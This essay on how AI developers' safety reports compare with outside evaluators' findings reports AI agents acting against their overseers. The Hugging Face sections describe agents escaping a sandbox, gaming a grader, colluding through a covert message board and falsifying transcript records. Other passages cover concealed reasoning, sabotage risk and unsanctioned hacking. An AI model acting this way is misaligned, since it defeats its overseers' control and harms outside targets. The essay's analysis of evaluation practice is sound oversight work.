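Both findings could be correct. OpenAI drew its tasks from everyday coding work, which probably offers few chances to attack anyone, whereas UK AISI was testing hacking. UK AISI's rate also doesn't estimate how often the public product would do this, because the classifiers were off. But OpenAI claimed that the model itself had become better at respecting boundaries, and the missing classifiers don't explain why Astra crossed them more often than Sol.

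Greater ability might explain part of the difference. Suppose both models attempted an attack in 35% of runs, an invented figure. If Sol succeeded in 18% of its attempts and Astra in 83%, they would complete attacks in about 6% and 29% of runs, despite being equally willing to try. UK AISI's result would then show that Astra was more dangerous in this setting, but not that it was worse behaved. Separate rates for attempts and completed attacks would help settle the question.

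The drop in flags on coding tasks is also ambiguous. METR had warned in its report on Sol that it might become more worried if later models showed much less overt misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI acknowledged in the Astra system card that evaluation awareness limits what it can conclude from its alignment results. UK AISI's finding is a good reason not to generalise from OpenAI's coding simulation to every kind of work, though it doesn't prove that Astra was hiding anything.

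Socket, a software security company, noticed that OpenAI's launch announcement, written for a general audience, omitted outside evaluations in which Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks and created fake identities. OpenAI described those evaluations in the system card, which specialists read. Different versions or test settings can't explain the omission, because OpenAI wrote both documents about the same release.

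Outside testers, like developers, can have reputations to protect. In July 2026, UK AISI gave AI agents live internet access during a hacking test, and some of them acted against real targets. Out-Law News' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and knew of no real-world harm. In its own account, OpenAI added that only two of the 19 involved Sol, and pointed out that UK AISI had enabled the internet access and disabled the model's cyber classifiers.

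Those additions favour OpenAI, but they are useful because they show that most of the incidents involved the other company's model and that the tester's choices contributed. They don't show that Sol was safer, since counts of two and 17 incidents mean little without the number of runs per model. UK AISI has since written about security changes to its evaluations.

### An early version of Claude Opus 4

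Apollo Research advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, whether publicly or inside Anthropic. In its May 2025 system card, Anthropic said it believed a test of the final model would have given more reassuring results.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the advice, but readers got an outside measurement of an earlier version and the developer's expectation about the final one. That expectation may well have been right, since Anthropic had kept working on the model after Apollo's test. But because Apollo didn't repeat the same tests on the final version, readers couldn't tell how much of the problem remained.

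METR later looked at some of the missing evidence as part of a wider review of whether Opus 4 might sabotage its users' or developer's work. Anthropic allowed METR to talk to Apollo about the early version, and answered METR's questions about a "deceptive AI" persona in early snapshots and what Anthropic had done about it. METR published the review in October 2025, five months after the model's release.

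### Reviews that reach the developer's conclusion

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was low. It called the risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in the body, which shows that even careful reviewers can use these grades loosely. METR accepted Anthropic's assessment of all nine ways in which sabotage might lead to catastrophe. It fully agreed with one of the three general claims supporting those assessments, that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, and mostly agreed with the other two.

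METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was about what Anthropic could learn from Opus 4's written reasoning. Anthropic argued that the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so dangerous goals would probably have become visible. METR replied that some misaligned behaviour might be almost instinctive and require no written reasoning, and that the model might also have learned to recognise tests without mentioning it. METR thought this unlikely to be a serious danger, mostly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

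Much of the review's value came before publication. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, which matters because such pressure can teach a model to hide its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed three significant and nine minor. Some of the published issues were new, so the two sides resolved more of the original ones than the drop in these totals shows.

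A reader who compares only the published documents will therefore see more agreement than there was at the start. The corrections made Anthropic's report more accurate, but they also hide part of what METR contributed. Anthropic and METR could show this contribution by publishing the first draft's main errors alongside the corrections, as METR did with the chain-of-thought example.

Some of METR's agreement also depended on Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, which METR could not directly verify. METR had time to interview only one employee about Anthropic's assurances, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

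For Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again agreed, but with more reservations, that the risk from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It considered several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis or experiments. It also knew of minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, which suggested that the assessment might have missed more. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

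Anthropic and METR reached the same conclusion from different evidence. Anthropic had to decide on the release before any public use, whereas METR could consider several weeks of it. METR's agreement in March is therefore stronger support for the view that Opus 4.6 turned out to be low-risk than for the case Anthropic had when it released the model. Several weeks without an incident are also weak evidence about rare catastrophes.

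METR has since reviewed individual sections of Anthropic's broader Risk Reports. For the August 2026 report, it published a review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings on 20 October and one of the section on automated research on 5 November. METR doesn't always endorse Anthropic's reasoning. For example, it criticized the argument about automated research. But reviews that arrive two or three months after a report may come too late to inform decisions about the models it covers.

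An outside evaluator can agree with a developer that a model's abilities have grown and still find less cause for alarm. Like OpenAI, Irregular found a sharp increase in Astra's hacking ability, but neither Astra nor Sol solved any challenge in Irregular's top category, Elite. Someone who read only Irregular's results might have doubted that Astra had reached the Critical level, because the more alarming evidence came from OpenAI's own expert-led tests.

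### Two reports on the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the two accounts that appeared on 26 August, a 37-page report by OpenAI and a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research. The pair is unusually informative because both sides explained the same events and had many of the same records.

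The outside team consisted of two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they agreed to spend two days at OpenAI, which then invited them back twice, for six days in total. The extra visits helped the team get more evidence. It started with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, pointed out the gaps, and ended with about 1,300, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

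OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July, and the team mostly studied the final week. OpenAI did not ask the team to examine how training had produced the behaviour, how well the company responded, or how the agents later compromised OpenAI's own systems. The team didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, though OpenAI used the team's findings in writing it.

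Within those limits, the outsiders described how the agents cooperated. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but took part because they thought it would help the group. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might benefit the others.

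OpenAI described the causes and the warnings it had missed. It acknowledged that its training had rewarded some cheating and that agents had been leaving each other messages since May. On 27 June, an alert led its staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July after fixing one vulnerability, and agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these missed warnings.

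OpenAI itself reported the most embarrassing facts about its conduct, which makes them credible. But the outside team had no mandate to look for any other such facts that OpenAI left out.

Where the two reports overlap, they differ on several points:

| Question | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Why did agents attack Hugging Face? | To find solutions to their tasks | Mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked |
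| Did agents alter records of their own actions? | No attempt OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see | About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries |
| How many test tasks may be impossible? | No model had solved 198 of 898, or 22% | The test's creators estimate 30% to 40% |
| How many Hugging Face credentials did an agent find on 10 July? | 14 | Two |

The outsiders have the better argument about the agents' motive. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, wrote that agents had developed a universal cheat for the test within four hours. They could already produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. Information about the scorer might have solved that problem, but looking for more answers would not have. OpenAI's explanation could still be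 true of some agents, since both reports describe agents downloading private datasets from Hugging Face. The motive matters because hundreds of agents working together to deceive a grader is more worrying than looking up answers, which is a familiar form of cheating.

The disagreement about altered records is harder to resolve. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, and all of these entries were small, obvious tests of the technique. Its researchers had the agents' actual transcripts, and guessed that a model checking for cheating would have read the same transcripts. OpenAI may have been describing attempts during training, or its graders and monitors may use a different log. If neither is true, its statement is wrong. OpenAI should explain which logs it meant, because its plans for preventing another attack rely heavily on monitoring what agents think and do.

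The two reports together suggest why models failed only 22% of the tasks when the test's creators estimated that 30% to 40% were impossible. According to METR, OpenAI's version of the test didn't check whether an agent had used the intended flaw. Some tasks that were impossible by the intended route could therefore have counted as solved. The test's creators may also have overestimated the number of impossible tasks.

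OpenAI's figure for the credentials is probably more reliable, since it was investigating the breach itself and had direct access to its infrastructure. The outside team reconstructed the agents' behaviour from transcripts. Three people had six days for about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 72 per person per day, and many were millions of words long. They delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

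The researchers caught serious mistakes in that analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, which could have made their behaviour seem more innocent. In a post on X reported by Mother Jones, Greenblatt wrote that the results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents, and METR could not rule out that it had lied in its analysis.

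The team traced a random sample of 100 messages to check its coverage, and concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the message board. This supports the overall account of who took part. Claims about what agents were thinking in a particular episode are less certain, because the researchers couldn't always read enough of a transcript to verify them.

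One of the investigators also published a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, whose subtitle calls the incident "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one. The essay gives that investigator's overall judgement. It doesn't prove that anyone softened the joint report, because none of the seven agreed questions covered how alarmed the public should be.

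### What a gap between reports can mean

A comparison can show that a developer was less candid than an outsider only if it holds other things constant. ARC Prize did this for the harness by testing one model both ways, so the difference between its two scores shows what the harness contributed. UK AISI and OpenAI used different tasks and settings for Astra, and readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from each. Differences in effort can also affect scores. METR got a much higher score than Anthropic from the same version of Claude Sonnet, which could reflect better elicitation rather than any attempt by Anthropic to hide the model's ability.

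Comparing two accounts of the same facts gives better evidence about candour. Examples are OpenAI's launch announcement and system card, and the reports on the Hugging Face attack. But people can honestly interpret the same records differently, as they did in the argument about the agents' motive.

Published pairs are also a selected sample. All of the models in these comparisons came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and most of the outsiders depended on those companies for early access or internal records. When a developer refuses such access, outsiders can find few disagreements. Evaluators and companies may also keep their worst disputes private, which would make disagreement look milder or rarer than it is. But journalists have more reason to write about a contradiction than about a report that confirms another, so disagreements may instead seem more common than they are. Nobody has published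 a list of all the outside evaluations that took place, so it isn't possible to say which bias is larger.

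## What evaluators say about their own terms

OpenAI's sample contract makes its own terms confidential, so outsiders seldom see what an evaluator has agreed to. Some evaluators attach an independence statement to a report, describing the contract, payment, access and review terms behind it. Evaluators have an interest in appearing independent, but an admission that a company could have blocked their conclusions is credible because they have little to gain from making it. An assurance that the company's review changed nothing important is weaker evidence, because an evaluator would want to give it whether or not it had given in to pressure.

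Most of the detailed testimony comes from METR. Its openness makes it easier to criticise than evaluators that have disclosed less, but isn't evidence that it is less independent.

### From confidential pilots to approved reports

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and in 2023 it took part in pilot tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR later wrote that nobody should consider it to have audited either model. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody formally expected its results to inform a release decision. It also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 system card that the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the final version, which was better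 at solving problems.

METR wrote this clarification because some people were unsure whether it was an auditor, even though it had never meant to claim that role and OpenAI had listed the experiments still needed for a reliable judgement. Readers who see an evaluator's name in a system card can evidently assume more scrutiny than took place.

Access could also lapse. In 2024 an outside researcher who tracked developers' safety practices found no sign that METR had received special access to unreleased models since those pilots. Anthropic had said that working with METR took significant science and engineering support. Someone familiar with the work recalled that Anthropic had been overhauling its systems and that the contacts on both sides kept changing. If inconvenience can delay access, an evaluator has a reason to be easy to work with, whatever it finds.

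By August 2025 METR was publishing its own reports on OpenAI's models, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve them first. Sato, a member of METR's staff, wrote that the review of the GPT-5 report had removed, among other things, details and specific wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. He said that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a document that METR didn't intend as formal oversight.

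The checklist matters because METR's conclusions rested partly on what OpenAI told it. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November summarized OpenAI's assurances. OpenAI said, among other things, that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them. Readers saw METR's summary, not OpenAI's exact words, and for one assumption METR wrote only that OpenAI had shared confidential information about it. The details of an assurance can matter a great deal, and METR's questions led Anthropic to revise a similar one that year.

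METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was also narrower than its GPT-5 report. It left out the risk of the model sabotaging work inside OpenAI, partly because a convincing assessment might require much deeper collaboration with the company.

METR gave its fullest account of an approval right in June 2026, in a footnote to its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wrote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was to check for confidential material, not to approve conclusions about safety. METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, and it was free to publish parts that depended only on now-public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore advised readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

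That legal right covered METR's judgement of OpenAI's ability to catch misbehaviour, an important part of the report that drew on internal incidents OpenAI had described to it. METR could have measured Sol's time horizon again once the model was public and published that result without permission. But if it had found the incidents alarming instead of broadly reassuring, OpenAI could have stopped it from saying so. The informal understanding might have held even then, but OpenAI's restraint in this case doesn't show whether it would have let METR publish a damning report.

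### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

A month earlier, METR had already worked under terms that gave companies no right to approve its public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk from AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. After each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could reveal, METR wrote the public report.

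A company could therefore withhold a fact but not remove a conclusion. METR could still state a conclusion without showing all the evidence for it, and readers would then have to take it on trust. The table lists the remaining terms and what each could keep from readers.

| Term | How it worked | What readers could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Silent exit | A company could leave at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information | That a company had taken part and left |
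| Redaction | A company could remove or anonymise non-public facts about itself | Which company a fact concerned, or the fact itself |
| Redaction summary statement | METR noted a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk | Supporting details that METR found interesting but not decisive |
| Courtesy draft | METR sent the companies a non-final draft a week before the planned publication, as a notice and not a request for approval | Probably little, since METR reported only minor edits for accuracy or to add information |
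| METR's own restraint | METR left out some unflattering claims and tried not to invite comparisons between companies | Minor criticisms, and which company was doing worst |

The option to leave silently gave the companies more power than their lack of a veto suggests. Under the terms, a company could read METR's private report about it and then leave. The option also gave companies leverage while they stayed, because METR could have lost a participant by arguing hard over a redaction. METR acknowledged that it had a "relatively high bar" for pushing back on redactions.

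In the redaction summary statement at the top of the report, METR wrote that, except where it had noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This is informative because METR could have issued a qualified statement instead. But it applies only to METR's conclusions about "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Redacted facts that had no bearing on those conclusions could still matter to a company's customers, staff or regulators. METR also said that some of the removed details had supported its key claims, so its full evidence was somewhat stronger than what it published.

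### How much candour METR lost

METR wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the project's design and smaller judgement calls. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment.

Dropping weak or marginal claims is ordinary editing if the same standard applies to praise and criticism. But METR mentions dropping only unflattering claims, and does so while explaining how relationships affected its work, so it probably applied a stricter standard to criticism. The published details would then be slightly kinder to the companies than METR's private view.

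METR doesn't seem to have softened its main finding. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to make them highly robust, and it expected the danger to grow substantially within months. A company is unlikely to have wanted that conclusion for its own sake. The bluntness of this finding is better evidence than METR's statement that it stood by its claims and conclusions despite all these pressures, since almost any evaluator would write that.

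This fits the prediction from economic theory that evaluators will soften moderate findings before they soften severe ones. But it is a single case, described by the evaluator itself, and outsiders can't compare the published report with the private ones.

The lack of comparisons may be the biggest loss. Someone deciding which developer to work for, buy from or regulate most closely would want to know which one monitored its agents worst. A published ranking would also put pressure on that company to improve. METR would have good reason to avoid comparisons if companies supplied different amounts of information, since the results could mislead, but it listed its restraint among the effects of its relationships.

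METR could show readers the size of the problem, without revealing secrets, by publishing how many redactions the companies requested, how many it contested and how many of those the companies withdrew.

METR was less forthcoming about these limits when it wrote to its donors. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, called the Frontier Risk Report "the most rigorous independent assessment" of catastrophic risks from AI development so far. It linked to the full report but did not mention silent exit, redactions or the claims METR had left out. Evaluators have donors to please, and those who read only the progress report would have got too simple a picture of METR's independence.

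### Terms for an investigation and a new model

In August 2026 METR and Redwood Research published their investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth an estimated $400,000. OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but it could redact any other non-public information. The two sides tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction, and METR again used a summary statement to tell readers that nothing else important to its conclusions was missing.

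METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public report to 30, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. The paraphrases preserve the meaning if the investigators understood it, but readers can't check them against the agents' own words.

OpenAI also gave feedback that went beyond redactions, and the investigators made "corrections and edits to structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. In the Sol evaluation two months earlier, by contrast, METR said that it had not changed its tone. Some of the edits may have made the report fairer or easier to read, but emphasis and tone also affect how alarmed readers become, and METR didn't publish the earlier wording.

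METR was unusually open about one of its motives. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and this affected their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction. Such a concern can soften a report even if the developer never asks for gentler wording. METR again stood by its substantive claims. The more alarmed essay that one investigator published on Planned Obsolescence expressed only personal views.

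On 22 September METR published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. *Updates*, METR's index of its posts, calls the evaluation an "independent, predeployment evaluation". It uses the same words for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, where OpenAI had the legal power to block some conclusions. "Independent" here means that an outsider did the work. It doesn't establish who could have stopped publication, so readers need to see the terms of each evaluation to know that.

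### How METR describes Anthropic's redactions

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, including the passages that Anthropic removed before publication. For the 2025 pilot, METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could judge whether Anthropic had removed anything that should have changed a reader's conclusions. Outsiders could not judge this from the public version.

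In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, METR judged the redactions by four criteria:

- how much Anthropic removed and what kind of information it was
- whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency
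- whether any redacted passage was material to METR's disagreements with Anthropic.

Anthropic had removed five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that one of the four contained commercially sensitive material but no intellectual property, and it would have labelled the public safety passage as operational security too. It concluded that revealing any of the five would have harmed Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released some of the information in one of them with little harm to itself.

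These criticisms are small, but they are more useful than a general assurance because readers learn how many passages are missing and why, and that METR checked each stated reason. In the Frontier Risk Report, by contrast, METR explicitly noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant.

However, Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions in private correspondence, and METR did not review whether each of those answers belonged in the public report. This left a gap in METR's check, because a company can leave a fact out of a report without redacting anything.

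METR disclosed some of what it had learned privately, including some unfavourable information. Anthropic told METR that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage, had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than reported. METR wrote that this made it slightly less concerned about the model's ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in other experiments. METR also disclosed that a scan of training environments for bad incentives had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic had reviewed those environments by hand, which removed much of METR's concern.

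Private correspondence with Anthropic also led METR to drop or downgrade some objections. METR marked where this happened, but readers often can't see how Anthropic persuaded it. In one case, METR removed an objection after Anthropic explained why Opus 4.6 refused AI safety research less often than earlier models, but METR did not publish the explanation.

METR has also begun to publish separate reviews of different versions of a report. METR (2026) reviewed the versions of the Opus 4.6 report that Anthropic sent it on 11 February and 3 March, and explained the differences in an appendix. In May, METR (2026) released an original and an updated review of Anthropic's argument about automated research, and recommended the original because it assessed the report as METR had first received it. This practice largely prevents corrections from hiding what an outside reviewer contributed, and it lets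 readers see which criticisms remained after the exchange. In the updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR still found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

### What METR's staff may say

An evaluator's staff often know more than their organisation publishes. METR's confidentiality policy limits how its staff can use such knowledge in public or in conversation. As METR described it in February 2026, the policy sorts information into six levels, ranging from public information to information restricted to a small group. It covers METR's funding, policy work and relationships with developers as well as unreleased models. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its output, and everyone refers to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda".

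Staff must not use non-public information when commenting on a developer. They may make specific, well-supported points from public information, for example that a company's safety framework lacks a component METR recommends. Outside official communications, they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no developer has a system close to being able to do a certain task. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

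METR needs rules like these because developers wouldn't share unreleased models with an organisation that leaked. It also warns its staff against confirming that they don't have access to a model, since someone who heard enough denials could work out which models they did have.

The rules prevent people with inside knowledge from giving the short overall judgement that outsiders most want, such as "this company's monitoring is much worse than its rivals'". They restrict reassuring comments as well as alarming ones. Readers should therefore draw no conclusion from a METR employee's silence about a particular company, and should give more weight to METR's official reports, which can include non-public facts with permission.

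### Money and access

Donors fund METR. In 2024 the Audacious Project, which pools money from philanthropists, raised about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research organisation RAND. About $17 million of that was for METR's own work, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

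These sums make direct financial pressure from a developer less plausible. The credits METR used in the Hugging Face investigation were worth less than 1% of the new commitments, so it could have paid for them itself. But it couldn't have bought the confidential transcripts, or made OpenAI accept an investigation. METR refuses developers' money, so its testimony about relationships suggests that an evaluator can depend on a developer for access alone. Donations can raise other questions, such as whether a donor holds shares in an AI company.

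More money lets METR refuse an engagement on bad terms and still employ its staff, which a poorer evaluator could not do. Its staff can then study released models without anyone's permission, but only after the public has access to them and usually without seeing the raw chain of thought or internal records.

### How other evaluators compare

SecureBio says it controls the wording of its own reports, which is hard to reconcile with the approval right in OpenAI's published contract excerpts. SecureBio may have negotiated a better contract, or it may be describing an understanding like the one METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol. Publishing the clause would settle the question. SecureBio also accepts money for its costs in some engagements, a financial tie that METR avoids.

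Apollo Research has published less about its terms. Readers learned of its findings on Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex from the developers' system cards. When an evaluator's work appears only in a developer's document, readers can't tell what the evaluator would have added or emphasised.

Commercial evaluators may stand to lose revenue as well as access, though Irregular did not disclose its terms in its assessment of Astra. Developers also commonly pay evaluators outside the specialist firms. Google paid the outside groups that tested Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024, which included academics and civil society organisations as well as companies. The groups designed their own methods and could lower the model's safety filters. A fee for time worked gives an evaluator less incentive to please the developer than a fee that depends on the result, but the evaluator may still want to be hired again.

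The British and American government institutes take no fee from developers, and their budgets don't depend on any company's approval. However, they test unreleased models through voluntary agreements, and companies can delay or limit their access. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with the American institute since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026. An outside researcher noted in 2024 that British officials and the press had reported that developers had committed to sharing models before release, but that the summit document supposedly containing this pledge had no specific commitments. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

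A government institute can therefore criticise a developer without risking its income, but it still has to consider whether the developer will give it access next year. It may also have political reasons for restraint, especially if its government is seeking investment from the same companies. SecureBio's staff have argued that the American government should require developers to give outside testers access, which would make it harder for a company to exclude a critical tester.

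### Do evaluators lend cover to developers?

Some critics think these compromises make outside evaluation worse than useless. One, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, describes evaluators as subordinates who depend on developers for access and "de facto help with their PR". He writes that insiders have told him they can't publicly oppose AI companies without losing that access. He also argues that evaluators put the burden of proof on the wrong side, because a model goes ahead unless an outsider shows it is dangerous, when the developer should have to show it is safe.

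His anonymous testimony is consistent with METR's published account that relationships matter, but it goes much further, and readers can't check it. METR has publicly disputed developers' reasoning and kept working with them, so criticism doesn't always end access. The critic also has an interest in the question, since he recommends that people who fund evaluations give their money to ControlAI or similar groups instead.

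His point about the burden of proof is stronger, because it holds even if every evaluator is honest. METR, for example, concluded that Sol was below the Critical level for self-improvement. A developer can cite a conclusion like that as a reason to proceed, even if the evaluator had limited access and meant only that it hadn't found enough evidence of danger.

People who disagreed with him replied that lawmakers find it easier to require evaluations once somebody knows how to do them, and that financial regulators also hire from the industry they oversee because the expertise is there. METR has taken a similar position on its own role since the 2023 pilots. It wrote then that its top priority was developing the science of evaluation, and that it didn't need to be an auditor to succeed. With Sol, it defended trying out third-party evaluation without the "additional friction" of formal oversight.

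That is a reasonable defence of doing the work, but making it means conceding much of what the critics say about independence. The defence also depends on readers noticing the concession. METR put its warning about OpenAI's legal right in a footnote, but the conclusion that Sol was below the Critical level is in the summary.

A reader of the Hugging Face investigation made a narrower criticism, aimed at OpenAI rather than the investigators. He praised their work but thought nobody should call the investigation independent "in any sense", because OpenAI could redact the report, limit future access and withdraw free credits. He argued that OpenAI got the good publicity of an independent investigation without the scrutiny. He wanted access and editorial freedom like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, or a law requiring companies to submit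 to investigation after serious incidents.

"In any sense" is too strong, because the investigators contradicted OpenAI about why its agents had attacked and whether they had falsified records. An investigation that only served OpenAI's publicity would probably have avoided both disagreements. But OpenAI set the scope, and other readers objected more to how narrow it was than to the redactions. Within that scope, the investigators could have candidly reported everything they found and still said nothing about the decisions that led to the attack.

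## Evaluators placed inside the companies

The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI and a list of seven questions. On 12 September 2026, less than three weeks after they published their findings, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators a role closer to an employee's. Sam Altman made a matching promise for OpenAI the same day. The companies and the evaluators then spent two months negotiating what the promises meant. Enough of the negotiations became public to show which points the companies conceded.

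### Two promises

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, with access to its internal systems and staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on every frontier developer to give a team of these evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei asked governments to require other developers to do the same.

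Under the terms Anthropic's CEO described, evaluators would get a desk, a badge, a company computer and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They could talk to employees directly and publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but could not remove findings just because it disliked them.

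When arguing for the plan, Amodei acknowledged that although Anthropic's model cards and risk reports already ran to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) cites this line to support her argument that a long report can still be incomplete. Someone with access to the company's systems can look for what a report leaves out.

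Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman, in a brief reply, agreed with Amodei and said OpenAI would adopt independent evaluators with employee-level access. Days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence", but also that they and the company should agree on scope and access before testing starts. That requirement doesn't fit easily with employee-level access, because an employee who studies risk can usually look into something odd without agreeing on the scope first.

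### A business partner as evaluator

Later in September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work. Anthropic hadn't yet decided what Faculty could see or how it would report.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation. The two companies already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Evaluators argued in an open letter that month that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

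Their objection is strong. A firm whose only contract with Anthropic is an evaluation risks that contract when it writes a harsh report, but Accenture would also risk the rest of its partnership. But unlike a specialist evaluator, Accenture doesn't need early access to AI models to stay in business, so it could survive a quarrel with Anthropic better than most. Which effect is larger depends on how much the partnership is worth to Accenture.

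Anthropic's own criteria count against the choice. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that in October Anthropic listed four requirements for outside evaluators: deep expertise, real independence, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. Anthropic defined independence as having no stake in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. A paid contractor with a joint business group would have to explain how it meets that test. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report", which is true but doesn't explain how the test is met.

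Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs. METR, for example, accepts no compensation for its evaluations. But donors can support only so many people. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that "the problem, as always, is money". If every large developer is to have a resident team, some teams will probably need fees, which are easier to defend when a common fund or a regulator pays them than when the company under examination does.

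### The argument over publication

In mid-October, Reuters reported on private talks about how much evaluators could publish. The report relies on anonymous sources, a document and the companies' replies, and these deserve different amounts of trust.

Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets, or that embedded staff would carry secrets to rivals. As late as 5 October, they said, both companies still wanted strict editorial control. One of them described two precautions under discussion: company employees might watch the evaluators work, and an evaluator embedded at one developer might have to stay away from the others during the placement. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have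 progressed. Another person, who knew about past dealings with the companies, said that to judge a model's risk, an evaluator may need the information a company most wants to protect.

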